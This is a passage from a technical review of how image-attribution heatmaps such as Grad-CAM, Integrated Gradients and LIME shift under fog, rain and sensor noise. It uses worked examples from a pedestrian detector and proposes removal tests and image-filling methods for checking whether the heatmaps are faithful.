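The table shows how the studies differ. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues tested eleven methods on ImageNet and ten medical datasets in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, a study of how methods rank that is included in the table.

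| Study | Changes to the image | Strengths | Which images count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar | noise, JPEG, brightness, rotation, shift | one each | top class unchanged |
| Sarkar and colleagues | four kinds of noise, two of blur, JPEG | up to three | class unchanged, for consistency |
| Repetto and colleagues | contrast, JPEG, speckle noise | no levels given | all test images |
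| Tětková and Hansen | brightness, hue, saturation, rotation, scale, shift | a continuous range | original classified correctly |
| Kowsar and colleagues | small perturbations | one limit on size | original classified correctly |

The table leaves out the adversarial attacks that Sarkar and colleagues and Repetto and colleagues also ran. None of the five studies includes fog or rain, so none measures how heatmaps change from light to dense fog. They also don't measure the share of the heatmap that falls on any object in the picture. All five test classifiers rather than detectors or driving systems. The only reasonably trustworthy figures for sensor noise are the ImageNet results under Gaussian noise, which cover a single strength.

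### Where the rankings agree and where they reverse

Grad-CAM++ was more stable than Grad-CAM by nearly every measure in both studies that tested them. The evidence comes mostly from Repetto and colleagues, because there are doubts about the other paper's numbers. Raw gradients and gradient times input did worst in Tětková and Hansen's tests, and Repetto and colleagues also count them among the more vulnerable methods. Methods that build coarse heatmaps from feature maps generally beat Integrated Gradients on SSIM and on measures of rank or position.

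The order of the methods reverses when stability is measured by distance. In Repetto and colleagues' tests of ResNet-50 on skin lesions, SmoothGrad had less than half the distance of Grad-CAM++ under JPEG compression and speckle noise, although it had lower agreement and SSIM. The likely reason is that SmoothGrad's heatmaps fill less of the image. If a sparse heatmap has 100 pixels at 1 and the rest at 0, and all 100 bright pixels move somewhere else, the distance is √200, or about 14. If each pixel in a broad heatmap covering 15,000 pixels changes by only 0.15, the distance is about 18, so the sparse heatmap counts as more stable even though it has changed completely.

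The ranking of methods by SSIM also changes between networks. With JPEG compression on skin-lesion images, Grad-CAM++ had a higher SSIM than SmoothGrad on ResNet-50 (0.78 against 0.61) but a lower one on VGG16 (0.69 against 0.82). Of the two transformer methods, tested on ViT with speckle noise, LibraGrad, which Repetto and colleagues combined with Grad-CAM++, had the higher agreement (0.80 against 0.55), while AttnLRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, had the higher SSIM (0.72 against 0.45).

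On the vision transformer ViT-Base, Kowsar and colleagues found that Grad-CAM heatmaps were less stable than those from Integrated Gradients combined with SmoothGrad. They measured sensitivity, the largest distance that a small perturbation can produce between two heatmaps, and got 0.40 for Grad-CAM and 0.15 for the combined method. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar had ranked Grad-CAM first on a similar transformer, but they did not test SmoothGrad, and their score does not include a distance between heatmaps. Grad-CAM's lead in their study was also smallest on that transformer. The two results are compatible, and neither supports a general ranking that an engineer could apply to a new network.

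Much of Grad-CAM's advantage in stability may come from its low resolution. On the convolutional networks in the *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, each Grad-CAM heatmap has only 49 separate values, stretched over 50,176 pixels, and Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that this coarse grid smooths out local disturbances. Integrated Gradients has no such smoothing, so a fairer comparison would average its heatmaps over the same 7 by 7 grid before measuring stability. If its scores then rose close to Grad-CAM's, engineers could get the same stability from any method by blurring its heatmaps, but they could no longer use them to tell a distant pedestrian from the road beside her.

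## Why does a heatmap move when the image degrades?

A stability score measures how much a heatmap changed, but not why. When fog moves the bright patch from the pedestrian to the road, the cause may be the attribution method, the software that colours the heatmap, or the detector. Only the last row of this table describes a change in what the detector uses.

| Cause | Methods affected | Evidence |
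|---|---|---|
| Gradients differ between similar images | Raw gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Formula, supported by tests with noise |
| The method counts brightness that fog adds | Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Experiment with shifted pixel values; formula for fog |
| Software rescales the heatmap | All | Arithmetic |
| Averaged gradients and a coarse grid | Grad-CAM and most of its relatives | Experiments without weather |
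| New segments and unusual masked images | LIME; the second problem also affects SHAP and occlusion | Inferred from the procedure |
| Random differences between trained networks | All those tested | Experiment without weather |
| The model uses other evidence | Any faithful method | Needs a removal test |

None of the experiments that isolate a cause used rain or fog, so applying their results to weather is an inference.

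### Gradients differ between similar images

Let g(x) be the raw-gradient heatmap of image x, with one gradient per pixel, and let δ be the change that a corruption makes to the image. The second derivatives of the target score determine how the heatmap responds. They form the Hessian, a table H with a row and a column for every pixel. Its entry Hᵢⱼ = ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ is the rate at which the gradient at pixel i changes as pixel j gets brighter. Expanding each gradient to first order gives

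gᵢ(x + δ) ≈ gᵢ(x) + Σ Hᵢⱼ δⱼ, summed over all pixels j

or g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + Hδ for short. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, used this formula to explain why tiny changes to an image can alter its heatmap. In a linear model, H is zero and every image has the same raw-gradient heatmap. In a deep network, a change to the road can alter the heat on the pedestrian.

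The earlier model multiplies two pixels, f = x₁·x₂. At (0.5, 0.5) the score is 0.25 and both gradients are 0.5, so each pixel gets half the heat. If noise darkens the first pixel by 0.2 and brightens the second by 0.3, the score falls only slightly, to 0.24, but the gradients become 0.8 and 0.3, and the first pixel's share of the heat rises to 73 per cent.

The Hessian also limits the change. According to *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), if its norm stays below L for all images within a distance r of the original, the gradients can change by at most L·r. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) derives a similar limit. But r is large for realistic corruption. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 moves a 224 by 224 pixel colour image a distance of about 58, because small errors in 150,528 values add up. Over that distance, the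 first-order formula is only a rough guide, and the limit may be too high to be useful.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, worked out the limit for a model with a single layer, f = h(w·x), where w holds one weight per pixel and h is a smooth activation function. Its gradient is h′(w·x)·w. When the image changes from x to x′, the gradient therefore changes by the difference between two values of h′, multiplied by w. That difference is at most the largest curvature of h times the change in w·x, which in turn is at most ‖w‖·‖x′ − x‖. Together these give

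‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ ≤ max|h″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

For Integrated Gradients with baseline b, they obtained

‖IG(x′) − IG(x)‖ ≤ ( max|h′| · ‖w‖ + ½ · max|h″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x − b‖ ) · ‖x′ − x‖

The first term in the brackets does not depend on the model's curvature. Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so its heatmap changes with the pixel values even when the model is linear.

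The single-layer model leaves out the effect that matters most for the pedestrian, which is heat moving from her to the road. Its gradient is always a multiple of the same w, so corruption can only strengthen or weaken the whole raw-gradient heatmap, and her object share stays the same whatever the curvature. Heat moves only when pixels interact, as in the two-pixel product. The general formula with H covers that case.

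Bhusal and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to images from three datasets and kept the pairs of clean and noisy images for which the prediction did not change. In normally trained networks, the similarity between the two heatmaps fell quickly as the noise increased. It fell less in networks trained to be less sensitive to small changes, as expected from the curvature argument. The experiment supports that argument but does not isolate curvature as the cause, because they did not measure the networks' curvature and such training may also change which features a network uses.

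Most convolutional networks use the ReLU activation, which makes them piecewise linear, so H is zero almost everywhere and the gradient jumps at the kinks between pieces. Suppose the score is the larger of two pixel values. At (0.51, 0.50) all the heat is on the first pixel, and at (0.50, 0.51) it is all on the second, although the score is the same. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) treats such kinks as points of unlimited curvature and shows that rounding them off lowers the maximum curvature.

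Ghorbani and colleagues changed every pixel of 512 ImageNet photographs at random by plus or minus 8 levels out of 255. This noise has a PSNR of 30 decibels, which makes it milder than level 1 of the Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. For raw gradients, Integrated Gradients and a related method, DeepLIFT, fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, but the overall shape of the heatmaps did not change much. Moving the heat from a lorry to the cloud above it required a perturbation designed for that purpose.

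In a single-layer model, a designed perturbation pushes w·x in the same direction at every pixel, while the effects of random changes mostly cancel. With equal-sized weights on 150,528 inputs, the designed perturbation has about 388 times the typical effect of a random one of the same size. Mild sensor noise is therefore more likely to reshuffle the heat within the pedestrian's coat than to move it to the road. Fog and rain are neither designed nor random from pixel to pixel, and this experiment gives no estimate of their effect.

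Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the heatmaps are correct in both cases, because each one accurately shows how the score responds to tiny changes in its own image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) leaves open whether such fluctuations reflect real features of the model or a limit of the method. Ghorbani and colleagues are right about tiny changes, but an auditor wants to know what would happen if the pedestrian weren't there. In the example where the score is the larger of two pixel values, the gradient puts all the heat on the first pixel, although blacking it out would lower the score only from 0.51 to 0.50.

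The curvature argument does not apply to heatmaps made from a transformer's attention weights, which record how strongly each patch draws on every other. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, showed that entropy, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread, limits how far these heatmaps can move. Softmax forces the weights to add up to one. A perturbation can change them a lot if the layer can concentrate them on a few patches, but only a little if the layer can only spread them almost evenly. Their analysis concerns designed perturbations, so it is a worst case for weather too.

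### Fog adds brightness that some methods count

Gradient times input can react to the brightness of an image even when the model's output doesn't depend on it. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, demonstrated this with two networks that classify handwritten digits. The first received pixels coded from 0 for black to 1 for white. For the second, they subtracted 1 from every pixel and corrected the biases, the constants that the first layer's neurons add to their weighted sums:

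new bias = old bias − w·m, with m = −1 for every pixel

The correction cancels the shift exactly, so both networks give the same scores and the same gradients for every digit. The raw-gradient heatmaps were identical, but the gradient-times-input heatmaps differed. In the second coding, white strokes have the value 0, so they get no heat whatever their gradient, while the black background has the value −1 and can get some.

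For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on the baseline. The two networks' heatmaps differed with an all-zero baseline, which represents black for the first network and white for the second, but matched when the baseline was set to the darkest pixel value, which represents black for both. But when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered pattern instead of a constant, and again corrected the biases, the pattern appeared in the Integrated Gradients heatmaps for every baseline they tried. SmoothGrad had the same fault whenever the method it was applied to did.

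The two networks compute the same thing, so any difference between their heatmaps is a fault in the attribution method. Fog doesn't isolate the method's fault in this way, because it reduces contrast as well as adding light, and nobody corrects the network's biases for it.

Let the score be the brightness of an object minus the brightness of its background, f = o − b, with o = 0.9 and b = 0.3 in clear air. The score is 0.6. Now add fog with t = 0.4 and A = 0.8:

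o′ = 0.4 · 0.9 + 0.6 · 0.8 = 0.84

b′ = 0.4 · 0.3 + 0.6 · 0.8 = 0.60

In fog, the score falls to 0.24. The gradients are +1 for the object and −1 for the background in both images, because the model is linear. In clear air, gradient times input is therefore 0.9 for the object and −0.3 for the background, and the object's share of the summed absolute values is 0.9/1.2, or 75 per cent. In fog, the values are 0.84 and −0.60, and the object's share is 58 per cent. But replacing the object's brightness with the background's reduces the score to zero in both images, so the model depends on the object exactly as it did before.

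The missing share comes from daylight scattered by the fog, which adds 0.48 at both pixels. The two amounts cancel in the score but remain in the heatmap, as part of the object's credit of 0.84 and the background's credit of 0.60.

For this linear model, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives the same numbers as gradient times input. Other baselines give quite different ones:

| Method | Object share, clear | Object share, fog |
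|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 50% | 50% |
| Gradient times input, or Integrated Gradients with baseline 0 | 75% | 58% |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0.8 | 17% | 17% |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline equal to the background (0.3, then 0.6) | 100% | 100% |

The object's share stays constant with a baseline of 0.8 because 0.8 is the colour of the fog. Fog shrinks every pixel's distance from that colour by the same factor, x′ − A = t·(x − A), and the factor cancels when the scores become shares. So whether the object's share appears to move depends on the baseline. A constant share can still be wrong. Here it is 17 per cent, although removing the object takes away the whole score. Only the last row agrees with the removal test, because its baseline is, in effect, the image without the object.

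Even the fog-coloured baseline fails when the background is farther away than the object. If t is 0.2 for the background instead of 0.4, the background's brightness in fog is 0.70, and the object's share with a baseline of 0.8 rises from 17 to 29 per cent.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, suggested a black baseline for object recognition because a black image shows no objects. It noted that pure noise would also work, but that black may give cleaner pictures of edges. An empty foggy street, however, is pale grey. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejected a black baseline for skin cancer because it would give a dark lesion almost no importance. With the same baseline, fog can give a dark object more importance by brightening it. In the earlier fog example, the brightness of the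 pedestrian's dark coat quadrupled. If the gradient stayed the same, the heat on the coat would quadruple too, even though its contrast with her face falls.

Averaging over many baselines reduces the effect. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) proposed drawing the baselines from a dataset, so that no single colour is automatically treated as unimportant. In the linear example, baselines with an average brightness of 0.45 give the object 75 per cent of the attribution in clear air and 72 per cent in fog.

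In the linear example, fog changes only the input's distance from the baseline. In a real network the gradients change too, and the two effects mix. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits Integrated Gradients into that distance and the gradients accumulated along the path from the baseline to the input. An engineer who saves both factors can see which one fog has changed.

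### Rescaling can dim an object whose heat is constant

Plotting software usually divides a heatmap by its largest value so that the colours run from 0 to 1. If the highest score in the clear image is 4, on a pedestrian, she appears at 1.0, the brightest colour. If her score is still 4 in rain but a bright streak reaches 10, she appears at 0.4, near the middle of the colour scale. Scaling can also hide a real change. If fog cuts her score from 4 to 1 and that is still the highest score in the image, she appears at 1.0 in both images.

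This can happen with any attribution method, and no experiment is needed to establish it. If the raw scores were saved, an engineer can check for it in a minute by plotting both heatmaps on one fixed scale.

Object share has a related problem, because it is also a ratio. If the pedestrian has 40 of the heatmap's 50 units of heat, her share is 80 per cent. Rain streaks that add 30 units elsewhere reduce it to 50 per cent, even though she still has 40 units. Reporting the raw heat inside her outline alongside the share helps.

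### Grad-CAM averages gradients over a coarse grid

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single averaged weight, so each map can add only its own pattern, or the inverse of that pattern, to the heatmap (*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, 2020). The heatmap therefore depends on where a feature occurs, because averaging removes the information about where the score is sensitive to that feature.

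Rain could shift a Grad-CAM heatmap because Grad-CAM weights every cell of a feature map by the map's average gradient. Suppose a feature map has two cells, one on a pedestrian and one on the road. The score's gradient is 2 in the pedestrian's cell and 0 in the road's, so the score is not sensitive to the road, and the average weight is 1. In dry weather the feature has strength 3 on the pedestrian and 0 on the road, and the heatmap has the same values. If rain streaks on the road then trigger the feature with strength 6, Grad-CAM gives 3 for the pedestrian and 6 for the road, although the score is still not sensitive to the road. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient, so it gives 6 for the pedestrian and 0 for the road in both dry and rainy weather.

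*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024) tested the fault directly on a VGG network that was trained to good accuracy on ImageNet but provably can't use the lower part of the image. Grad-CAM and the other class activation methods tested, except HiResCAM, still highlighted content in that part. The rain example extends this error to weather by inference.

Some networks, such as ResNet-50, average each final feature map over all cells and feed the averages to one linear layer. The gradient is then the same in every cell of a map, so averaging it loses nothing, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM should produce the same heatmap at that layer. Sarkar and colleagues nevertheless reported different robustness scores for the two methods on ResNet-50. Either they used an earlier layer or there is another problem with their figures.

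The coarse grid causes errors of its own. In *On the Incongruencies of Visual Explanations and Their Robustness*, Buono, Sheikholharam Mashhadi and colleagues (2025) enlarged heatmaps from 7 cells to 224 pixels wide, using images of simple shapes for which they knew which regions mattered. Some of those regions disappeared from the heatmaps, and regions that didn't matter lit up. Images with different important regions could end up with the same heatmap. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) also reports artefacts from the usual interpolation and replaces it with a smoother kind.

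In such a grid, a pedestrian who fills a quarter of one cell can receive only about a quarter of that cell's heat. If the strongest activity moves one cell down, the bright patch moves 32 pixels, which may be enough to put it on the road. A cell's position is also only a loose guide to what the network used, because each cell draws on an area much larger than the block of pixels it covers, so heat on the road may come partly from the pedestrian's own pixels.

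### LIME divides the degraded image differently

LIME segments an image by colour, so noise can break up a segment and fog can merge two. Suppose the pedestrian covers 300 pixels and has her own segment in clear air. All the heat of that segment falls inside her outline. In fog her coat is close in colour to the road, and LIME puts her in one segment with 700 pixels of road. LIME applies one score evenly across the segment, so only 30 per cent of its heat now falls on her, even if the detector relies on her exactly as before.

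LIME's procedure implies that a change in the segments can change the heatmap, but none of the studies of corruption described so far has measured how much of LIME's instability this explains. With synthetic corruption, a simple test would be to run LIME on the foggy image with the segments from the clear one.

Hiding segments also causes a problem. A black patch differs by 0.30 from a road with brightness 0.30, but by 0.60 from the same road in the fog of the worked example. The patch then stands out twice as strongly and may even look like a person in dark clothes. LIME fits its linear model to the scores of such images, so part of the change in the heatmap can come from the detector's response to the patches. Occlusion and SHAP have this problem too, but with a fixed grid of patches their segments don't change.

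Sarpong and Commey distinguish two meanings of "absent". Under the first, software fills the hidden part of the image with reference values, regardless of what the rest shows. Under the second, it averages over images that are plausible given the visible part, so in fog it would fill the gap with more foggy street. The second avoids the odd patches that reference values can leave, but requires a good model of what foggy streets look like. The two methods give the same Shapley values only if the features are independent, which neighbouring pixels are not.

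### Two trainings of one network give different heatmaps

Training starts from random weights and processes the images in random order. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured in 2023 how much this affects heatmaps. They trained 30 copies of ResNet18 on ImageNette, ten easy classes from ImageNet, and the copies reached nearly equal accuracy, between 87.4 and 89.1 per cent. For each image they averaged the 30 heatmaps and divided the size of the average by the size of the variation around it:

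r = ‖mean heatmap‖ / ‖standard deviation‖

When r is below 1, the variation is larger than what the networks have in common. The last column of the table gives the approximate cosine similarity between heatmaps from two separately trained networks, r²/(1 + r²), where a similarity of 1 means the same pattern.

| Method | r | Similarity between two trainings |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 2.36 | 0.85 |
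| LIME | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Raw gradient | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| SHAP | 0.39 | 0.13 |

Grad-CAM's ratio isn't always above 1. For VGG19 on CIFAR-10 it was 0.82, though this was still the highest in the group. Starting every training run from the same weights raised the ratio for raw gradients only from 0.69 to 0.83, so the random order of the images also matters.

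This experiment isolates training randomness. Unlike the other causes, training randomness can't move the heatmap of a single finished detector, because the detector's weights don't change between a clear image and a foggy one. It matters when an engineer compares two networks, for instance before and after retraining on foggy images. For most of these methods, the heatmaps would differ a great deal even if the second training had used the same clear images as the first. A fair comparison therefore needs several separately trained copies of each network.

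Differences between trained copies of the same network may also affect how a heatmap responds to fog. One copy of a detector might still highlight the pedestrian while another, equally accurate, does not. Woerl and colleagues did not test this, but their results make it risky to draw general conclusions from one trained network, as most stability studies do. They attribute some of the variation to the copies responding to different features of the same class, rather than to error.

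### The model uses other evidence

A heatmap can also move because the detector has started relying on something else in the image. Fog could plausibly cause this because it fades distant things more than near ones. Suppose a detector's score is the stronger of two signals, one from the pedestrian thirty metres away and one from crossing markings ten metres away. In clear air the signals are 0.9 and 0.65, so the pedestrian sets the score. In the densest fog of *SynFog*, the pedestrian keeps 55 per cent of her contrast and the markings keep 82 per cent. If the signals shrink in proportion to contrast, they become 0.50 and 0.53, and the markings set the score.

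Removing the pedestrian lowers the detector's score from 0.9 to 0.65 in clear air but doesn't change it in fog. In fog, the detector would therefore report a pedestrian even if nobody were there, and a faithful heatmap highlights the crossing.

Buono and colleagues describe a more general version. Networks store many features in overlapping form and often have several ways to reach the same output, so when a corruption weakens one route, another can take over without changing the prediction. On this view, an unstable heatmap can be a sign of a robust model. That is possible, but it depends on which evidence takes over. The robustness is useful if a detector switches from a pedestrian's face to her legs, but not if it switches to the road markings.

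The shifted and fragmented heatmaps in *AR2* fit this explanation better than most because class activation maps, in their original form, weight the feature maps with fixed numbers from the network's last layer. These weights are the same for clean and corrupted images, so neither changing gradients nor added brightness in the attribution formula can be the cause. If the target class is the same, the contributions to its score come from other cells of the grid, apart from any effect of rescaling. Each cell takes in much of the photograph, so identifying which pixels feed those cells requires a removal test on the degraded image.

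## Can a heatmap omit an object that the model still uses?

A heatmap can omit an object that the model still uses. In the linear fog example, the object's share of the heat fell although the model depended on the object exactly as before. That model had only two pixels and a simple formula, so anyone can see the dependence by reading the formula. With a real detector, an engineer has to remove the pedestrian from the foggy image and measure the change in the score. If the score drops sharply without her but the heatmap no longer highlights her, the heatmap has omitted an object that the detector still uses.

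### The removal test

The test compares the pedestrian's object share with the relative fall in the target score when she disappears:

relative fall = [f(xₛ) − f(xₛ without the object)] / f(xₛ)

Here xₛ is the image at severity s. The engineer removes the pedestrian from the foggy image, because removing her from the clear one would only show what the detector uses in clear air. The target is always the pedestrian score at her location. Repeating this at every severity gives one curve for the share and one for the fall.

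Almost any edit can disturb a detector, so the test also needs a control. The engineer uses the same filling method to replace an object-free region of the same area and shape, and records that fall too. Several control regions are better than one, since a single region might contain something the detector uses.

Suppose that detectors A and B give identical results in clear air. In fog, they also give the pedestrian the same score and the same object share. These numbers are invented:

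| | Object share | Score | Score without her | Relative fall | Fall for control region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air, both detectors | 55% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 67% | 3% |
| Fog, detector A | 12% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 67% | 3% |
| Fog, detector B | 12% | 0.60 | 0.57 | 5% | 3% |

When the pedestrian is removed in fog, detector A still loses two thirds of its score, as it did in clear air, so its heatmap has omitted an object that the detector uses. Detector B loses 5 per cent, hardly more than the control, so its heatmap correctly shows that the detector is using other evidence. The fault is in the detector, not the attribution method, because detector B would report a pedestrian with a score of 0.57 on an empty kerb. The removal is needed to distinguish the two detectors because their scores and object shares in fog are the same.

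A heatmap can also keep highlighting an object that the detector has stopped using. This would happen with the pedestrian if the share stayed at 55 per cent in fog while the relative fall shrank to 5 per cent.

The share and the fall can differ even in clear air, because the fall also depends on what replaces her. As with the share alone, the important measure is the change from the clear image to the foggy one. An engineer should decide how large a change counts before looking at the results. The criterion could be, for example, that the share halves while the relative fall changes by less than a tenth.

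The result also depends on the scale of the score. When the score is a probability, detector A's relative fall is the same in both conditions. In log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), removing her lowers detector A's score by 3.04 in clear air and 1.79 in fog, so by that measure it relies on her about 40 per cent less in fog. She is still an omitted object, since detector B's log-odds fall by only 0.12, but a closer case could be classified differently on the two scales. Log-odds and other logits can also be zero or negative, which makes dividing by them meaningless, so the plain difference is the better measure for them.

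### Small scores and unequal regions

Relative falls in a score become erratic when the score is close to zero, and dense fog pushes scores towards zero. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) illustrate this problem in a benchmark for segmentation models, *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*. Their target score was the average probability of a class inside an object's hand-drawn outline. They covered the hottest fifth of the heatmap's pixels inside the outline with a mean colour and recorded the relative fall in the score, then did the same with the hottest fifth outside it. They ran this test on three networks and two sets of everyday photographs, Pascal VOC and SBD.

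For Seg-XRes-CAM, a gradient method made for segmentation, covering pixels outside the object on Pascal VOC changed the score by 98 per cent on average. The change was about 27 per cent for one network, 12 per cent for another and 257 per cent for the third, DeepLabV3. A probability can't fall by more than 100 per cent, so covering the background must have raised the score to several times its original value in some images. Sakib and colleagues attribute the outlier to the network. The change was probably so large because a network that barely recognises the object gives it a score near zero, and the relative change is divided by that score. If a pedestrian scores 0.02 in dense fog and 0.07 after an edit, the relative change is 250 per cent, although neither score would trigger a detection. A removal test should therefore also report the absolute difference, and leave out the relative change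 when the original score is below a fixed threshold.

The benchmark also does not match the area selected outside the object to the area selected inside it. If the object fills 10 per cent of the photograph, a fifth of its pixels is 2 per cent of the image, while a fifth of the remaining pixels is 18 per cent. Because the benchmark uses the heatmap to select pixels, it tests how well the heatmap ranks them rather than whether the model depends on the object.

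Within those limits, the method that scored highest on faithfulness was the least stable. It builds its heatmap by covering the cells of a grid one at a time, and it produced the largest falls in score inside the object, partly because it measures falls in the same score that the benchmark uses. Its heatmaps were the least stable under mild noise, blur and changes of brightness and contrast, whereas those from Seg-XRes-CAM were the most stable. A blend of the two methods produced larger falls inside the object than Seg-XRes-CAM in all 17 runs. But Sakib and colleagues measured faithfulness only on uncorrupted photographs, so their results do not show whether a heatmap that changed under noise had also become less faithful.

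### What to put in the object's place

Removing the pedestrian means replacing her pixels with others, and the detector will respond to the new pixels. A drop in the score may therefore come from the replacement rather than her absence, as with the patches that LIME hides.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, deliberately built this fault into a network. They set the weights by hand to make the network count the pixels of a few known colours and name the most common one. Then they added channels that respond to any unfamiliar colour and feed random amounts into the counts. Covering part of the image with an unfamiliar colour therefore changes the output unpredictably, even though that colour has no meaning for the task. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the usual perturbation tests are unreliable on kinds of input the model has not seen. Because they designed the network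 to behave this way, it shows how a removal test can fail but not how often trained detectors have the problem.

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) show in *Seeing without Looking* how much the choice of filling matters for trained models. They asked vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, whether a named object was present in photographs that contained it. They then blacked out the object's exact shape, blacked out the whole box around it, or had an image generator replace it with something unrelated. The table gives the fraction of questions that each model answered "yes".

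| Model | Original | Shape blacked out | Box blacked out | Object swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

For Qwen3-VL-32B, the relative fall is 6 per cent with the black shape, 23 per cent with the black box and 64 per cent with the swap. An engineer who used only the black shape would conclude that the model, like detector B, hardly relies on the object, while one who used only the swap would place it close to detector A.

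Lan and colleagues infer from the high figures for the black shape that the surrounding scene is enough for a "yes". The scene may partly explain them, but a black patch shaped like a baseball glove still shows the glove's outline. The box hides the outline too, so the "yes" answers that remain are better evidence that the model uses the scene. The swapped images also support this, if the generator removed the object completely.

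They also recorded how strongly each model preferred "yes", as log p(yes) − log p(no). This margin shrank after each of these edits, even when the answer stayed the same. For example, if the probabilities of "yes" and "no" go from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.60 and 0.40, the margin falls from 2.9 to 0.4, but the answer is still "yes". A removal test should therefore record the score rather than the label. The study didn't test heatmaps or weather, so it can't show whether a heatmap would have omitted these objects.

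Fog and noise make the filling harder. With synthetic fog, the cleanest method is to remove the pedestrian from the clear photograph, fill in the street behind her, and then add the fog. The fog must match the distance of the new background, because a distant house front with only as much fog as the pedestrian had would look too crisp. With sensor noise, both versions should receive identical random noise after the filling. Otherwise the filled area shows up as a smooth, pedestrian-shaped patch in a grainy image. A photograph taken in real fog has no clear version to start from, so the engineer needs a generator that can produce a plausible foggy street.

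### Filling by diffusion

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, use a diffusion model for this kind of filling. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic images by many small corrections. Their method, FUD, keeps the visible pixels fixed, puts noise in the hidden ones, and then repeats the step

xₜ₋₁ = xₜ + c · ∇log P(xₜ) + √(2c) · ε

The gradient of log P(xₜ) makes the image look more like a real photograph, c sets the size of the step, and ε is fresh random noise. After every step, the visible pixels go back to their original values.

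On its own, this could put the object back, because people often stand at kerbs and a good generator might fill the gap with another pedestrian. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues subtract a second gradient, ∇log P(y | xₜ), which comes from the model under test and points towards images that the model would assign to class y. They apply it only after about 5 per cent of the steps, because the model's gradients mean little while the image is mostly noise.

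They tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. A separate program tried to distinguish the edited images from ordinary ones, with a score of 0.5 meaning guessing and 1 meaning perfect separation. On ResNet-50, it scored 0.897 for the usual deletion and 0.686 for FUD. On ViT-B/16, it scored 0.878 and 0.645. The filled images were therefore much harder to tell from ordinary ones, but still recognisable as edited. The model's confidence also fell more steadily with FUD as more pixels were removed. For Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50, a measure of this steadiness with a maximum of 1 was 0.22 for the usual deletion and 0.69 for FUD.

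These figures may not apply to removing a whole pedestrian. FUD is designed to score heatmaps, so it hides pixels in the order a heatmap ranks them, and with Integrated Gradients those pixels are scattered across the image. With half of the pixels hidden, the filled images matched the originals with a PSNR of 34 decibels, an error of about 2 per cent of the brightness range. The generator had evidently used neighbouring pixels to restore most of what was hidden. Removing a whole pedestrian leaves none of her pixels to copy, so the hole is harder to fill well, but the generator is also less likely to restore her.

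The second gradient pushes the filling away from the class, possibly further than an empty kerb would be. The score could then drop even if the detector had never used the pedestrian, and the heatmap would wrongly seem to have omitted an object the detector uses. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge a related problem and don't score images that keep only the unimportant features, because the gradient term would amplify adversarial effects there. Filling control regions in the same way would expose the bias, since the score would drop for them too.

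FUD also takes a few seconds per image. A test with 1,000 photographs, five severities and four fillings for each would need 20,000 fillings, or about 17 hours at three seconds each. That is practical for an audit, but the generator in the FUD experiments was trained on ImageNet and might not produce realistic foggy streets.

### Filling with adversarial pixels

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, avoid both blank patches and generators. They compute an adversarial copy of the image, x_adv, by changing the pixels slightly in ten steps, each of which increases the model's error. They make the changes just large enough that accuracy on fully replaced images drops to about the level of guessing. Then they copy the adversarial pixels into the selected region and leave the rest alone:

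x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · x_adv

M is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. Applying this to the pedestrian would change only the pixels of her coat and face.

Their most useful contribution for a removal test is a check on the filling method. They rank the pixels at random and replace them starting from either the top or the bottom of the ranking. A random ranking contains no information about which pixels matter, so accuracy should fall equally fast in both directions, and any difference comes from the filling. The difference was generally closer to zero with AIM than with black pixels or interpolation from neighbouring pixels. A control region serves the same purpose in the removal test.

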